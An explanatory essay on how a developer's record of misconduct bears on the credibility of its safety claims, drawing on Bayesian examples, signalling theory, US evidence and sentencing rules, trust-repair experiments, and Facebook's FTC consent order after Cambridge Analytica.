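# How a developer's past misconduct affects the credibility of its safety claims

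## What makes a safety claim believable, and how a bad record changes that

A safety claim is any statement by a developer that a product or practice is safe. Companies that make medicines, aircraft, social networks and AI systems regularly issue such claims, and regulators, customers and bystanders often have to act on them before anyone outside the company has checked them. How much they should believe a claim depends partly on the evidence the company shows them, and partly on what the company gains if they believe it and whether it has deceived people before. Economists have models of how a company's incentives and record affect its credibility, and courts have rules for weighing them, and the two agree more than one might expect.

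Safety claims can be about the past, the present or the future. A denial is a claim that an alleged wrong did not happen or was not the company's fault ("We never sold that data"). An assurance is a claim that something is safe now ("The filter works"). A commitment is a claim about what the company will or will not do ("We will not release a model that fails this test"). AI developers put many of their commitments into a safety framework, a document in which they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will then apply.

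The tense of a claim determines what an outsider could check, even in principle. A denial concerns past events, which have usually left records that a court can order the company to hand over. An assurance concerns the present, so an outsider with enough access can test it today. When a company makes a commitment, an outsider can test only the company's intentions, and those can change later without anyone having lied.

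### Facts that only the developer can see

The company holds most of the evidence that would settle these questions. An AI developer knows which tests it ran before a release and which it skipped, what its staff warned about, how often users have reported harm since the release, and what its unreleased models can do. Outsiders can buy a car and crash it to test its safety, but if they pay for access to an AI model, they can probe its answers without seeing the training data or internal logs. A few thousand harmless answers are weak evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million answers.

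The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the evidence rules of the US federal courts, has faced a similar difficulty in considering how judges should treat AI output offered as evidence. It worries that any unreliability will be "buried in the program and difficult to detect", and that nobody can cross-examine a program. Under its draft guidance, a judge would ask what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have access. In May 2026 the committee chose to study the draft further instead of proposing it, so the guidance isn't binding, but its questions cover things that people outside an AI company tend to lack.

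So outsiders take the developer's word, and the developer can let them down through incapacity or bad faith. A competence violation is a breach of trust caused by a lack of skill or care, as when the developer tests badly and misses a fault. An integrity violation is a breach caused by dishonesty or disregard of accepted principles, as when the developer finds the fault and tells customers there is none. The two can look identical from outside, because in both cases the company called an unsafe product safe. They differ in what people at the company knew at the time, which is another fact that only the company can see, and a company in trouble has every reason to plead carelessness. Much of the research on trust repair, which studies what a wrongdoer says or does to regain trust after a violation and whether it works, uses this distinction.

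### How firmly the misconduct is established

A bad record can only count for as much as the proof behind it. The grades below run from the firmest to the weakest.

A court finding carries the most weight because both sides have had the chance to present evidence and challenge the other's, and someone with no stake in the outcome has decided. An appeal may overturn the finding, but it still counts while the appeal is pending. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. House of Representatives printing, with amendments up to December 2024), a conviction under appeal can still be used to challenge a witness's honesty, and the other side may tell the jury about the appeal.

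An admission, such as a guilty plea or a statement of facts that the company signs, is nearly as good. Companies seldom confess to things they did not do, but they do plead guilty to lesser offences to avoid trial on worse ones, and an admission covers only what it states. A plea of no contest, in which a defendant accepts conviction without admitting guilt, is harder to classify. Federal rules bar its use as evidence against the defendant in later trials, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the guidelines that federal judges consult when they punish companies, counts it as a criminal adjudication.

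A settlement without an admission of guilt is harder to interpret. It often takes the form of a consent order, a binding settlement with a regulator that imposes duties on the company. The regulator had investigated and thought it had a case, but blameless companies also settle because trials are slow, expensive and risky. In federal court, a party may not use a settlement to prove that the disputed claim was valid.

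In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, conceded that it gives up the chance to obtain findings of fact when it settles. It did so in *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), which ended a 1972 policy requiring companies that settled to promise not to deny the allegations in public. Companies may now settle and then deny the allegations, and the SEC will not enforce the promises that earlier defendants signed. The agency knew of no case in over fifty years in which it had tried to reopen a settlement because of a broken promise, and most other federal agencies never had such a rule. The change still affects how to interpret a company's silence after an SEC settlement, because that silence is now voluntary rather than a condition of settling.

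Sworn testimony is one person's account under oath. A witness who lies risks prosecution, and in a federal trial a lay witness may testify only from personal knowledge. But a written declaration or a legislative hearing may involve no cross-examination, and even honest witnesses can misremember.

Allegations are the remaining category, and include complaints in lawsuits, anonymous accounts in newspapers and accusations by rivals. They are easy to make, but many are true, and court findings generally begin as allegations.

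The order is a rule of thumb. Testimony supported by the company's own emails can be better evidence than a settlement in which nobody admitted anything. The grade measures only how sure one can be that the misconduct happened, not how bad it was.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives how far a bad record should lower belief in a safety claim, provided the input probabilities are known or assumed. The numbers here are invented.

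Suppose every developer is either honest, and says its product is safe only when it is, or opportunistic, and always says so. A regulator initially puts the chance that a product is safe at 70% and the chance that its developer is honest at 90%. The developer then says the product is safe.

Out of 1,000 such situations, the product is safe in 700, and in all of those the developer says so, whichever type it is. In the other 300 the product is unsafe, and only the opportunists, a tenth of the total, call it safe. That makes 30 false claims against 700 true ones. The regulator's belief that the product is safe should rise to 700/730, or about 96%. In general, with a prior belief *p* that the product is safe and confidence *h* that the developer is honest, belief after the claim is

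*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)).

Suppose documents now emerge showing that the developer deceived people about an earlier product, and that 2% of honest developers (perhaps because of a rogue manager) and 40% of opportunistic ones would have such a record. Among 1,000 developers, 18 of the 900 honest ones and 40 of the 100 opportunists would have one. This developer is one of those 58, so confidence in its honesty falls from 90% to 18/58, or about 31%. The same claim about the same new product now brings belief in the product's safety to only about 77%.

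Of the 77% probability that the product is safe, 70 points were there before the developer made any claim. Its claim used to add 26 points and now adds 7. The chance that a product it calls safe is in fact unsafe has risen from about 4% to about 23%.

| What the regulator knows about the developer | Confidence that it is honest | Belief that the product is safe, after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No bad record | 90% | 96% |
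| Unproved allegation of deception | 78% | 91% |
| Documented deception | 31% | 77% |
| Certainly opportunistic | 0% | 70% |

The second row shows how the grade of evidence affects the result. The calculation depends on the ratio between the rates for opportunistic and honest developers, which is 40 to 2 for a documented deception. The ratio is much smaller for a mere allegation, because honest companies are accused too. The row assumes that 50% of opportunistic developers and 20% of honest ones face an allegation. The last row shows that a known liar's safety claim is no evidence either way, because someone who says "safe" whatever the facts gives the listener no information about safety.

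A competence violation makes a safety claim less credible by casting doubt on the developer's tests. If a developer is trusted to be honest but its tests miss half of all dangerous faults, it will call half of its unsafe products safe. Its claim brings belief that a product is safe to 82%, not much better than the suspected liar's 77%. Better testing would make this developer's claims more credible, and in the meantime its account of what it tested remains believable. Better testing would not help with a developer that would say "safe" whatever the tests found. An independent auditor or monitor, an outside party with access to a company to check whether it keeps its obligations, might help in that case because it can catch some of the false claims.

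The example makes two doubtful assumptions. It holds the 70% fixed, but a developer willing to deceive people may also build worse products, in which case belief should fall further than the table shows. It also assumes that only the honest type ever says "not safe", which makes that statement perfectly believable from anyone, but real companies sometimes exaggerate a danger for their own purposes. Still, as a rough guide, an admission that costs a company money deserves more belief than an assurance that earns it money, even when the company's record is poor.

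### Cheap talk, and reputations built to be spent

An opportunist would always say "safe" because the sender gives up nothing by saying it. Economists call a message like this cheap talk if the listener also cannot verify it and it binds nobody. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. They showed that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender can still convey some information, but only coarsely. In equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), the sender divides the possible truths into bands and in effect reports only which band the truth lies in.

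Their standard example can be applied to safety claims. Suppose a product's true safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants its reliance on the product to match that number, while the developer wants reliance to be slightly higher, say by 0.1. Precise reports then fail, because a developer at 0.5 would report 0.6, the public would learn to subtract the difference, and the developer would inflate further. But the developer can still report truthfully whether safety is below or above 0.3. If the report is "below 0.3", the public sets its reliance at the midpoint of that range, 0.15, and if it is "above 0.3", at 0.65. A developer whose product is exactly at 0.3 wants reliance of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Developers above 0.3 prefer the higher level of reliance and those below prefer the lower, so both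 tell the truth. If the developer's bias reaches 0.25, no such split works and its statements carry no information.

In this model, no one has a bad record. The public knows the developer's bias exactly, and that bias alone makes the developer's statements vague. A developer under heavy commercial pressure to release would therefore have a credibility problem even if it had never deceived anyone, and adjectives such as "robust" or "responsible" should do little to change a listener's mind. The developer can be more credible by sending a costly signal, an act that is informative because a dishonest company would lose too much by imitating it.

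In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender speaks only once. Companies make claims over many years, and a lie now can make people less willing to believe them later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models repeated communication with a receiver who does not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy and can learn this only from what the sender does. In this model, a sender becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, which allows people to sustain long dealings without a binding contract.

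Enemies know this too, so an enemy has reason to tell the truth while little is at stake, build up a reputation, and then "cash in". Suppose a developer's good name is worth $50 million to it in future business. It will not sacrifice that name to hide a fault worth $1 million, but it may well do so for a launch worth $200 million.

If that is right, a clean record on small matters is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist, and it makes ten true statements about minor things. If opportunists lied about half of all minor things, those statements would raise confidence in the developer's honesty from 50% to over 99.9%. If opportunists save their lies for larger matters and tell the truth about minor things 95% of the time, confidence rises only to 63%. A detected lie is much stronger evidence than any one of those true statements,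 because an honest developer had no reason to tell it.

It is debatable how well this applies to companies, because Sobel's sender is a single agent with fixed motives, while a company is made up of many people and can dismiss the ones who lied. Firms with a bad record often say that the managers responsible have left, and sometimes they have. But a firm can say this whether or not it is true, and the pressures that led to the first deception may remain after those managers leave.

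### Judging the evidence and not the speaker

An old objection to considering a developer's record is that one should judge the evidence and not the speaker. Logic textbooks classify judging the speaker instead as a fallacy, the *ad hominem* argument.

The objection is right about arguments that a listener can check. If a convicted fraudster publishes a mathematical proof, or a safety test that anyone can rerun, others can verify the result without trusting the fraudster, and a regulator who refused to look would be ignoring useful information. But when a developer reports that it ran 400 internal tests and found nothing alarming, the only evidence is the developer's word. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the developer would be to say so if it were false, so judging the evidence means judging the developer.

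Economic theory has the same division. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, sorts most earlier work into two families. In models of verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, while in models of cheap talk, the sender can say anything. When the sender cannot lie, the listener needs less trust but still has to ask what is missing. If a developer publishes three tests that it passed, and everybody knows that it ran ten and could have published them all, the sensible guess is that the other seven went badly. If nobody outside knows how many it ran, they again have to decide how far to trust the developer, and its record matters. A verifiable commitment tries to move a promise from the second family to the first by letting outsiders check whether the company kept it without relying on the company's word.

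Many safety claims fall between those that readers can easily check and those they must take on trust. A 200-page technical report may be checkable in principle, but a legislator who has only an afternoon to read it will take most of it on trust. In such cases, the developer's record is a reasonable guide to which claims to check when time is limited, but it should not influence the conclusion of a check that someone has carried out.

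### Past misconduct in US law

American law draws a similar line. Under Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may not use a past crime or wrong to prove someone's character and then argue that the person acted in character on the occasion in dispute. For example, a party may not argue to a jury that "they hid a fault last time, so they hid one this time." The past can still be relevant, but the concern is that jurors will give it too much weight or punish the defendant twice for the same thing. *Character Assassination*, a Columbia Law Review article about how to amend the rule, calls the ban on trial by character a cornerstone of the American criminal process and describes a split among federal appeals courts over how to apply it.

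The exceptions are broad. A court may admit evidence of the same past wrong to prove motive, intent, plan, knowledge or absence of mistake. Knowledge and absence of mistake bear directly on whether a violation was one of competence or integrity. A company that says it overlooked a fault is less likely to be believed if it knowingly concealed the same sort of fault before. Rule 406 goes further for organisations, allowing a court to admit evidence of an organisation's routine practice to prove that it followed that practice on a particular day.

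The law is much readier to consider past conduct when the question is whether to believe a witness. Under Rule 609, a court must admit a witness's conviction for any crime that has a dishonest act or false statement as an element, however light the punishment. If more than ten years have passed since the conviction, or since release from prison if that came later, the conviction is admissible only if its value as evidence substantially outweighs the prejudice it causes. Miller (2014), in a teaching text on the impeachment of witnesses, points out that this is still reasoning from past to present conduct, but the conclusion is now that the witness has a propensity to deceive and is probably deceiving the court. The law is more cautious when there is no conviction. Rule 608(b) lets a judge allow questions about past lies in cross-examination, but the questioner may not use outside evidence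 to prove them.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 7 to 2 to recommend final approval of a change that would make convictions for crimes other than dishonesty harder to use against a defendant who testifies. The committee recommended the change because it found that many courts had been admitting convictions that were merely inflammatory. The provision on dishonesty would stay as it is. A history of lying bears on whether to believe a statement in a way that a history of violence or pollution does not. That reasoning applies to companies too, although the rules themselves don't transfer neatly, since witnesses are people and a corporation's conviction is not its employee's.

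Courts explicitly consider a company's own record at sentencing. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines, a convicted organisation starts with a culpability score of 5, and the final score sets the multipliers that a judge applies to a base fine. The score rises by 1 point if the company committed the new offence within ten years of a criminal adjudication for similar misconduct, or of civil or administrative adjudications for at least two separate instances of it. It rises by 2 points instead if the new offence came within five years. Allegations that were never adjudicated add no points. The earlier misconduct only has to be similar in nature, so fraud on a public health programme counts when the new offence is another kind of fraud.

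Under the guidelines, concealment adds more points than repetition. Obstructing the investigation adds 3 points, while promptly reporting the offence before any threat of exposure, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility subtracts 5. Leaving other factors aside, a firm with a similar conviction from three years earlier would score 10 if it obstructed and 2 if it came forward. The guidelines also specify when a company that claims to be a different company keeps its old record. A business that reorganises as a new legal entity keeps its predecessor's history, as does each division after a merger, but a subsidiary with separate management and accounts is judged only on its own record.

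## What experiments show about apologies, denials and promises after wrongdoing

Psychologists and management researchers have measured how people weigh a bad record. In a typical experiment, volunteers hear an accusation against a person or company, read or watch the response, and then rate how much they trust the accused. The response may be an apology, a denial, a refusal to comment or a promise to do better. When the accusation is of dishonesty, volunteers usually trust the accused more after a denial than after an admission, at least until someone proves the accusation true.

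### The accountant and the tax return

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, set the pattern for much of this work. They showed 200 students on business courses a filmed interview with an applicant for a job as a senior tax accountant, and asked them to imagine they were the manager hiring her. In the film, the recruiter mentions an unconfirmed report from the applicant's last firm that she filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax code well enough (a competence violation), and half that she had done it on purpose (an integrity violation). The applicant then either apologises, admitting responsibility and saying it will not happen again, or denies the accusation and blames office politics at her old firm.

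The students rated her on scales from 1 to 7. When she was accused of ignorance, students who saw her apologise rated her integrity higher on average (5.32) than those who saw her deny the charge (4.27). When she was accused of dishonesty, they rated it lower after an apology (2.73) than after a denial (4.39). Willingness to hire her followed the same pattern, with smaller gaps. It averaged 4.56 after an apology and 4.22 after a denial when the charge was ignorance, and 3.57 after an apology and 4.45 after a denial when the charge was dishonesty.

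In a pilot study, another 71 students rated the applicant just before and just after hearing the accusation of dishonesty, without seeing her response. The accusation alone, though unproved, cut their rating of her integrity from 5.11 to 2.14. A denial reversed about three-quarters of that drop and an apology about a fifth, although the comparison is rough because the ratings come from different groups of students.

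Kim and colleagues explain the reversal with a theory of how people judge character. Most people assume that an honest person will not cheat in any situation, while a dishonest person will behave honestly whenever cheating doesn't pay. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character, but one honest act as only weak evidence of good character. They judge competence the other way round, because a skilled accountant can have a bad day but an unskilled one can't do excellent work. An apology confirms guilt and also signals an intention to improve. Confirming guilt does little damage to trust after a mistake, and the intention to improve helps repair it, but after a fraud the damage is much greater and the intention is hard to believe.

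This is partly rational, since a single detected lie also outweighs any one true statement in Sobel's model. The students also had some reason to prefer the applicant who denied the charge, because she might have been innocent, while the one who apologised had admitted guilt.

The charges the students heard all described the same false tax return and differed only in how they explained it. Students gave the highest integrity rating to the applicant who apologised for not knowing the tax code. So a company that has deceived people would do best, if it could, to persuade them that it had been careless and then apologise.

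### When proof arrives later

In a second experiment, with 444 students, Kim and colleagues followed the applicant's response with a memo giving the result of a state accountancy board investigation, which found her either guilty or innocent.

If the board found her guilty of the dishonest version, students knew that an applicant who had denied it had both cheated and lied. They still rated her integrity at 2.72, about the same as the 2.63 they gave an applicant who had admitted it and apologised. But they were less willing to hire her, rating their willingness at 2.82 after a false denial and 4.07 after an apology. Kim and colleagues thought it irrational to penalise false denials so little on most measures, and suggested that managers should reward honesty more.

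These ratings give a rough idea of what a guilty person stands to gain by lying. Suppose the applicant did cheat and cares only about getting hired. Denying gained her 0.88 points in the first experiment, where no proof emerged, and lost her 1.25 points in the second, where proof did emerge. Denial is therefore her better choice if the chance of proof is below 0.88 / (0.88 + 1.25), or about 41%. If she cares only about looking honest, denial is better whatever the chance of proof. The 41% is only an illustration, because the calculation combines two samples and treats rating points as if they were money, but it suggests that whether candour is worthwhile depends heavily on the likelihood of an authoritative finding.

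A false denial did much more harm when the original fault was a mistake. Students who learned that the applicant had misfiled the return out of ignorance rated her integrity at 4.60 if she had apologised and 2.62 if she had denied it, which is as low as the ratings for deliberate cheats. Her lie had in effect added an integrity violation to a competence violation.

Applicants also did worse if they apologised for something they had not done. Among applicants the board cleared of dishonesty, those who had apologised scored 3.39 for integrity, and those who had denied it scored 5.30. A company that apologises for something it did not do, perhaps to end bad publicity, may not regain the trust it lost even if an inquiry clears it.

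### Declining to comment

Lawyers often advise an accused company to say nothing. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues tested this response in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007) by adding a third version of the interview, in which the applicant says that the matter is complicated and should stay confidential between her and her old firm. They expected silence to combine the drawbacks of the other two responses, because it neither disputes guilt, which people care about after an alleged fraud, nor offers any sign of improvement, which they care about after an alleged mistake. They also drew on evidence that people tend to believe a statement when they first hear it and discard it only if they have a reason and some attention to spare, and silence gives them no reason to discard the accusation.

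The results, from 102 graduate business students, fit this fairly well. When the charge was dishonesty, willingness to hire was 3.29 after silence, closer to the 3.06 after an apology than to the 4.29 after a denial. Integrity ratings fit less well, since the 3.57 after silence was closer to the 4.41 after a denial than to the 2.22 after an apology.

After studying job applicants, Ferrin and colleagues studied corporate leaders. They showed 241 undergraduates in Singapore news reports, made with actors, about the chief executive of an invented technology company. In the reports, he persuades his staff to accept a pay cut of about 10% by promising to give up preferred shares worth about a tenth of his own pay. A month later, anonymous sources allege that he received the shares anyway. When the sources said he had known all along that he could not give them up, students rated his integrity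 at 2.81 after a denial, 2.49 after a refusal to comment and 2.27 after an apology. When the sources said he had not known, the ratings were 3.99, 3.60 and 4.70. On the questions about how much risk students would take with an executive accused of dishonesty, silence did as well as a denial, although the theory had predicted that it would be a poor choice.

Ferrin and colleagues give "neither admitting nor denying" formal charges as an example of this kind of silence. The SEC has since decided to let companies settle and then deny its allegations. A settlement without findings of fact leaves guilt unproved, and if the laboratory results carry over, denial is the response that works best for those accused of fraud in that situation.

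### Companies accused of wrongdoing

Specialists in crisis communication, who study how organisations respond to public trouble, long recommended apology in general, and most of their experiments seemed to support it. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, reviewed those experiments and found several reasons to doubt that they settled the matter. Most used accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which resemble competence violations, so one would expect apology to work better than denial. Physical evidence often left the company little room to deny anything. Many experiments measured the company's image but not people's willingness to rely on it. Some also combined the apology or denial with something else. In one, the company that apologised also offered to pay victims' medical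 bills, and in others the company that denied wrongdoing also tried to shift the blame.

Fuoli and colleagues ran a cleaner test with 282 students at Lund University in Sweden. The students read newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented Swedish energy company whose executives were accused of bribing foreign officials to win contracts. In the weak-evidence version, the investigation was unfinished and all the alleged recipients denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. A second article, dated two days later, reported either that the company had admitted the bribery and apologised or that it had dismissed the allegations as groundless.

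Students who had read about the hidden-camera film still rated the company's integrity higher after a denial (3.16) than after an apology (2.43), although the researchers had expected apology to do better when the evidence was strong. After a denial, students also thought the company cared slightly more about other people. There was no reliable difference in how competent they thought the company was or in how willing they were to rely on it.

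The table shows these results beside the earlier ones for integrity violations. Each figure is the average rating after a denial minus the average after an apology, so a positive number means denial did better.

| Experiment | Evidence of guilt | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire or rely on the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, applicant | Hearsay | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| Ferrin and colleagues, applicant | Hearsay | +2.19 | +1.23 |
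| Ferrin and colleagues, chief executive | Anonymous sources | +0.54 | +0.44 |
| Fuoli and colleagues, company | Unfinished investigation | +1.15 | +0.72 |
| Fuoli and colleagues, company | Hidden-camera film | +0.73 | +0.15 |
| Kim and colleagues, applicant | Official ruling | +0.09 | −1.25 |

The questions and samples differ, so only large differences between rows mean much. Still, much of the apparent conflict seems to come from how conclusive the evidence was. The Swedish students rated the strength of the evidence in the hidden-camera version at 4.84 out of 7, which leaves room for doubt and may be why a firm denial worked. Kim and colleagues' students had an official ruling, which left almost no doubt.

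The results also depend on how trust is measured. In both the Swedish experiment and the one with the ruling, when the evidence was stronger, denial did worse on questions about relying on the accused than on questions about the accused's integrity. A regulator mostly faces the first kind of question, because it must decide whether a company may keep selling its product. However, Kim and colleagues also asked some general questions about taking risks with the applicant, and on those a false denial did her no harm.

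Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018), in *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, found that apologies have two opposing effects on trust. In their experiment, 368 people judged an organisation that had committed an ethical violation and then apologised, made an excuse or refused to account for itself. An apology repaired trust better than the alternatives to the extent that people found it more credible, but it also led them to hold the organisation more responsible, which weakened the repair. The experiment therefore gives only qualified support for apologising. *Denials and apologies*, another study of the subject, proposes much the same two routes, responsibility and perceived sincerity, and notes that few researchers have measured sincerity.

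If both effects are real, which one is larger depends on how strong the evidence against the company is. When nobody can prove anything, a denial is believable, and an apology makes the company responsible for something it might otherwise have avoided blame for. Once a court has ruled against the company, it is responsible whatever it says, and only an apology is still credible. None of these experiments seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results in the table better than the view that companies and individuals need different rules.

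The wording of a denial can also make it more persuasive. In *Denial and Empathy* (2019), 240 American undergraduates imagined confronting a boss whose dishonesty had deprived them of a promotion or the whole accounting department of its bonuses. A boss who expressed understanding of their anger regained more trust than one who did not, and the students rated the boss's integrity markedly higher when that understanding was combined with a denial. A guilty boss can express sympathy as easily as an innocent one, so the sympathy ought to have given the students very little evidence about whether the denial was true.

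### Promises from someone who has lied

The experiments above all measure trust just after a response. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tracked it over seven rounds of a game played for money. In each round, the participant has $6 and can keep it or pass it to a partner. If the participant passes it, the money triples to $18 and the partner decides how much to give back. The participant gains $3 if the partner returns $9 and loses the $6 if the partner returns nothing.

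The 262 participants, nearly all aged between 19 and 22, thought their partner was another player, but the researchers had fixed the partner's moves in advance. The partner returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Before the first two rounds, half the participants received messages falsely promising to return $12. Before round 3, some received a handwritten promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither. Since every participant saw the same moves, any difference in trust came from the messages.

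The lies increased trust at first and harmed it later. In round 2, participants who had received the false messages passed their money 35 percentage points more often than the others, even though they had already seen the partner break one promise. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each message changed the share of participants who passed their money, according to the model that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the results. The bottom row combines two of their estimates.

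| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of earlier lies, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Effect of a promise if there were no lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Effect of a promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |

When a partner had been selfish but had not lied, a promise immediately raised the share of participants who passed by 58 percentage points, compared with about 7 when the partner had lied. The first group's advantage then faded because participants who had received no promise saw that their partner was now playing fairly, and they caught up. An apology alone made little difference in any round.

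The top row is more discouraging for companies with a record of deception. In round 3, people who had been lied to were no less trusting than people who had only lost money, since both groups had just lost money twice. After both groups saw the same run of fair play, the people who had not been deceived began to trust again, but many of the deceived did not. The long-run figure is extrapolated from a few rounds and has a standard error of 17 points, so seven rounds can't fully support the claim by Schweitzer and colleagues that trust "never fully recovers" after deception. But the gap between the two groups was already 36 points in round 6, which participants actually played.

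This refines an older idea about the asymmetry of trust. Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, argued in 1993 that lost trust can take a long time to rebuild and sometimes never returns. Schweitzer and colleagues tested that view and found it too pessimistic about selfish behaviour alone, since consistent good conduct repaired the damage. It held up much better when the selfish behaviour was accompanied by lies. A developer that released a bad product and said so is therefore in a better position to make promises than one that released the same product and called it safe.

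Evidence on how past crises affect later ones is limited. Fuoli and colleagues expect a company's reputation and previous crises to affect whether people believe its denial, and they cite Coombs, a leading researcher on crisis communication. But the company in their own study was fictional and had no history, and Kim and colleagues chose to study people meeting for the first time. Kim and colleagues mention one experiment on cooperation, by Bottom and others in 2002, in which admissions worked better than denials after a short acquaintance and denials worked better after a longer one. That pattern would give established firms less reason to admit wrongdoing, though Kim and colleagues saw no reason why the difference between competence and integrity should disappear in longer relationships.

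### Penalties, rules and binding contracts

Conduct did most to restore trust in the money game, and other researchers have studied what wrongdoers can do as well as what they can say. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Apologies helped to restart cooperation, as did offers of penance, in which the cheat accepts a loss. *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups* (Kim, Cooper and colleagues, 2012) draws on such work, including a 2011 study by Dirks and others. It lists penance, reparation and regulation (accepting rules or controls that limit future misconduct) among the acts that can repair trust, and adds that the effect of a trust-repair strategy often depends on the kind of violation.

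Acts should be more persuasive than words if they are hard to fake, but some acts are easier to interpret than others. Schweitzer and colleagues report an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which binding contracts hindered trust, because people attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract rather than to the partner. By the same reasoning, if a regulator forces a company to accept a monitor, the company's good behaviour afterwards is only weak evidence that it has changed. Volunteering for a monitor should be stronger evidence, provided that a company with something to hide would not do the same. The difference may not matter much for public safety, because a monitor who can catch violations is useful whatever the company's motives.

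Evidence from real companies is harder to find. In *Repairing trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations*, Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer (2015) studied Siemens, a German engineering group that pleaded guilty in the United States in 2008 to accounting offences connected with bribery. They concluded that tightening the company's internal rules was an appropriate response, but that such changes had ambivalent effects. A case study cannot show how much trust Siemens would have regained without the new rules.

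According to *Breaking the vicious cycle of low trust in decision-making authorities* (Brockner and Bianchi, 2012), people tend to react fairly well to an authority they distrust only when the outcome is good and the process is fair. A distrusted developer might therefore gain little from one safe release if nobody knows how it decided that the release was safe.

### From student volunteers to regulators and large firms

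The participants in the interview, chief-executive, bribery and money-game experiments were all students. Most of them judged a single episode involving someone they had never heard of, and lost nothing if they were wrong. The main result still held among American, Singaporean and Swedish students, who all preferred a denial to an apology when the charge was dishonesty and the proof was incomplete. The size of the preference is much less consistent. On perceived integrity, it was 2.19 points for Ferrin and colleagues' job applicant and 0.54 for their chief executive, so the larger figure should not be used to predict how the public will treat a corporation.

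Fuoli and colleagues question how widely their result applies. Swedes have unusually high confidence in their courts and live in one of the least corrupt countries in the world, so the students may have assumed that a guilty Swedish company would not dare to lie. The experiment also took only about 20 minutes, so its results don't contradict other researchers' argument that a defensive response does more harm in the long run because it leaves people unsure what the company will do next.

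Severity may matter too. *Repairing Broken Trust Between Leaders and Followers* combined a laboratory study with people's accounts of real incidents, and found that a better apology led to more forgiveness, and through it more trust, mainly when the offence was moderately serious and deliberate. Findings about a misfiled tax return may therefore not apply to a product that injures people.

Denial should be less attractive when a company faces regulators rather than these volunteers. Regulators can demand documents and question staff, which raises the chance of proof, and the students who had to make a hiring decision after an official ruling responded badly to a false denial. Regulators also deal with the same companies for years. A company may still deny wrongdoing to reassure customers and investors, who have none of these powers and may no longer be paying attention when a finding arrives.

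Regulators often decide in groups, and Kim and colleagues found that trust was generally harder to regain from a group than from an individual. The difference came from the arguments members put to one another, not mere conformity. Discussion also changed judgments that members had already formed alone, but judging alone first did not change what the group decided. The groups' extra harshness faded when the accused chose the response that suited the charge, which for dishonesty is denial. So a commission discussing a company accused of deception may be no better protected against a well-chosen denial than one official would be.

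None of these experiments involved an AI developer. The closest parallel to a developer that has deceived people and then makes a new commitment is the partner in the money game who lied twice and then made a promise. That partner had an advantage over companies because participants saw after every round what he had returned or, if they had kept their money, what he would have returned. People who stop using a company's product don't learn how it would have treated them, and those who keep using it may see only what the company, a journalist or a court discloses.

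## Facebook's promised investigation after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 Facebook promised to find out which apps had misused its users' data and to tell the people affected. It was already under a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that settled charges that it had made false claims about privacy. In September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, found that the company, now called Meta, had wilfully deceived the public about the promised investigation and other matters.

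### The 2012 order and its assessors

In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with eight counts of deception. It alleged, for example, that Facebook had said outside apps would receive only the data they needed to work, when those apps could reach nearly all of a user's personal data. Facebook settled and denied the allegations, although Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, conceded publicly that the company had made "a bunch of mistakes". The twenty-year consent order took effect in 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected privacy and required a privacy programme that an outsider would assess every two years.

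Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and FTC staff had to approve the choice. The order required the assessor to list Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. PwC tested whether the controls operated as Facebook's management had described them. Only the first report went to the FTC automatically. Facebook kept the later ones and had to hand them over if the agency asked.

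Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, offered a personality quiz as a Facebook app, and roughly 300,000 people installed it. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about their users' friends, so the quiz gathered data from about 87 million profiles. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients later included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

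PwC's kind of assessment was badly suited to catching Kogan's misuse of Facebook data. It checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so an assessor can accurately pass a company whose procedures are too weak. Facebook's rules allowed the quiz to collect data about users' friends, so the collection did not trip any control. Kogan broke the rules by passing the data on, but he did so outside Facebook's systems, where the company had little besides his agreement to its terms.

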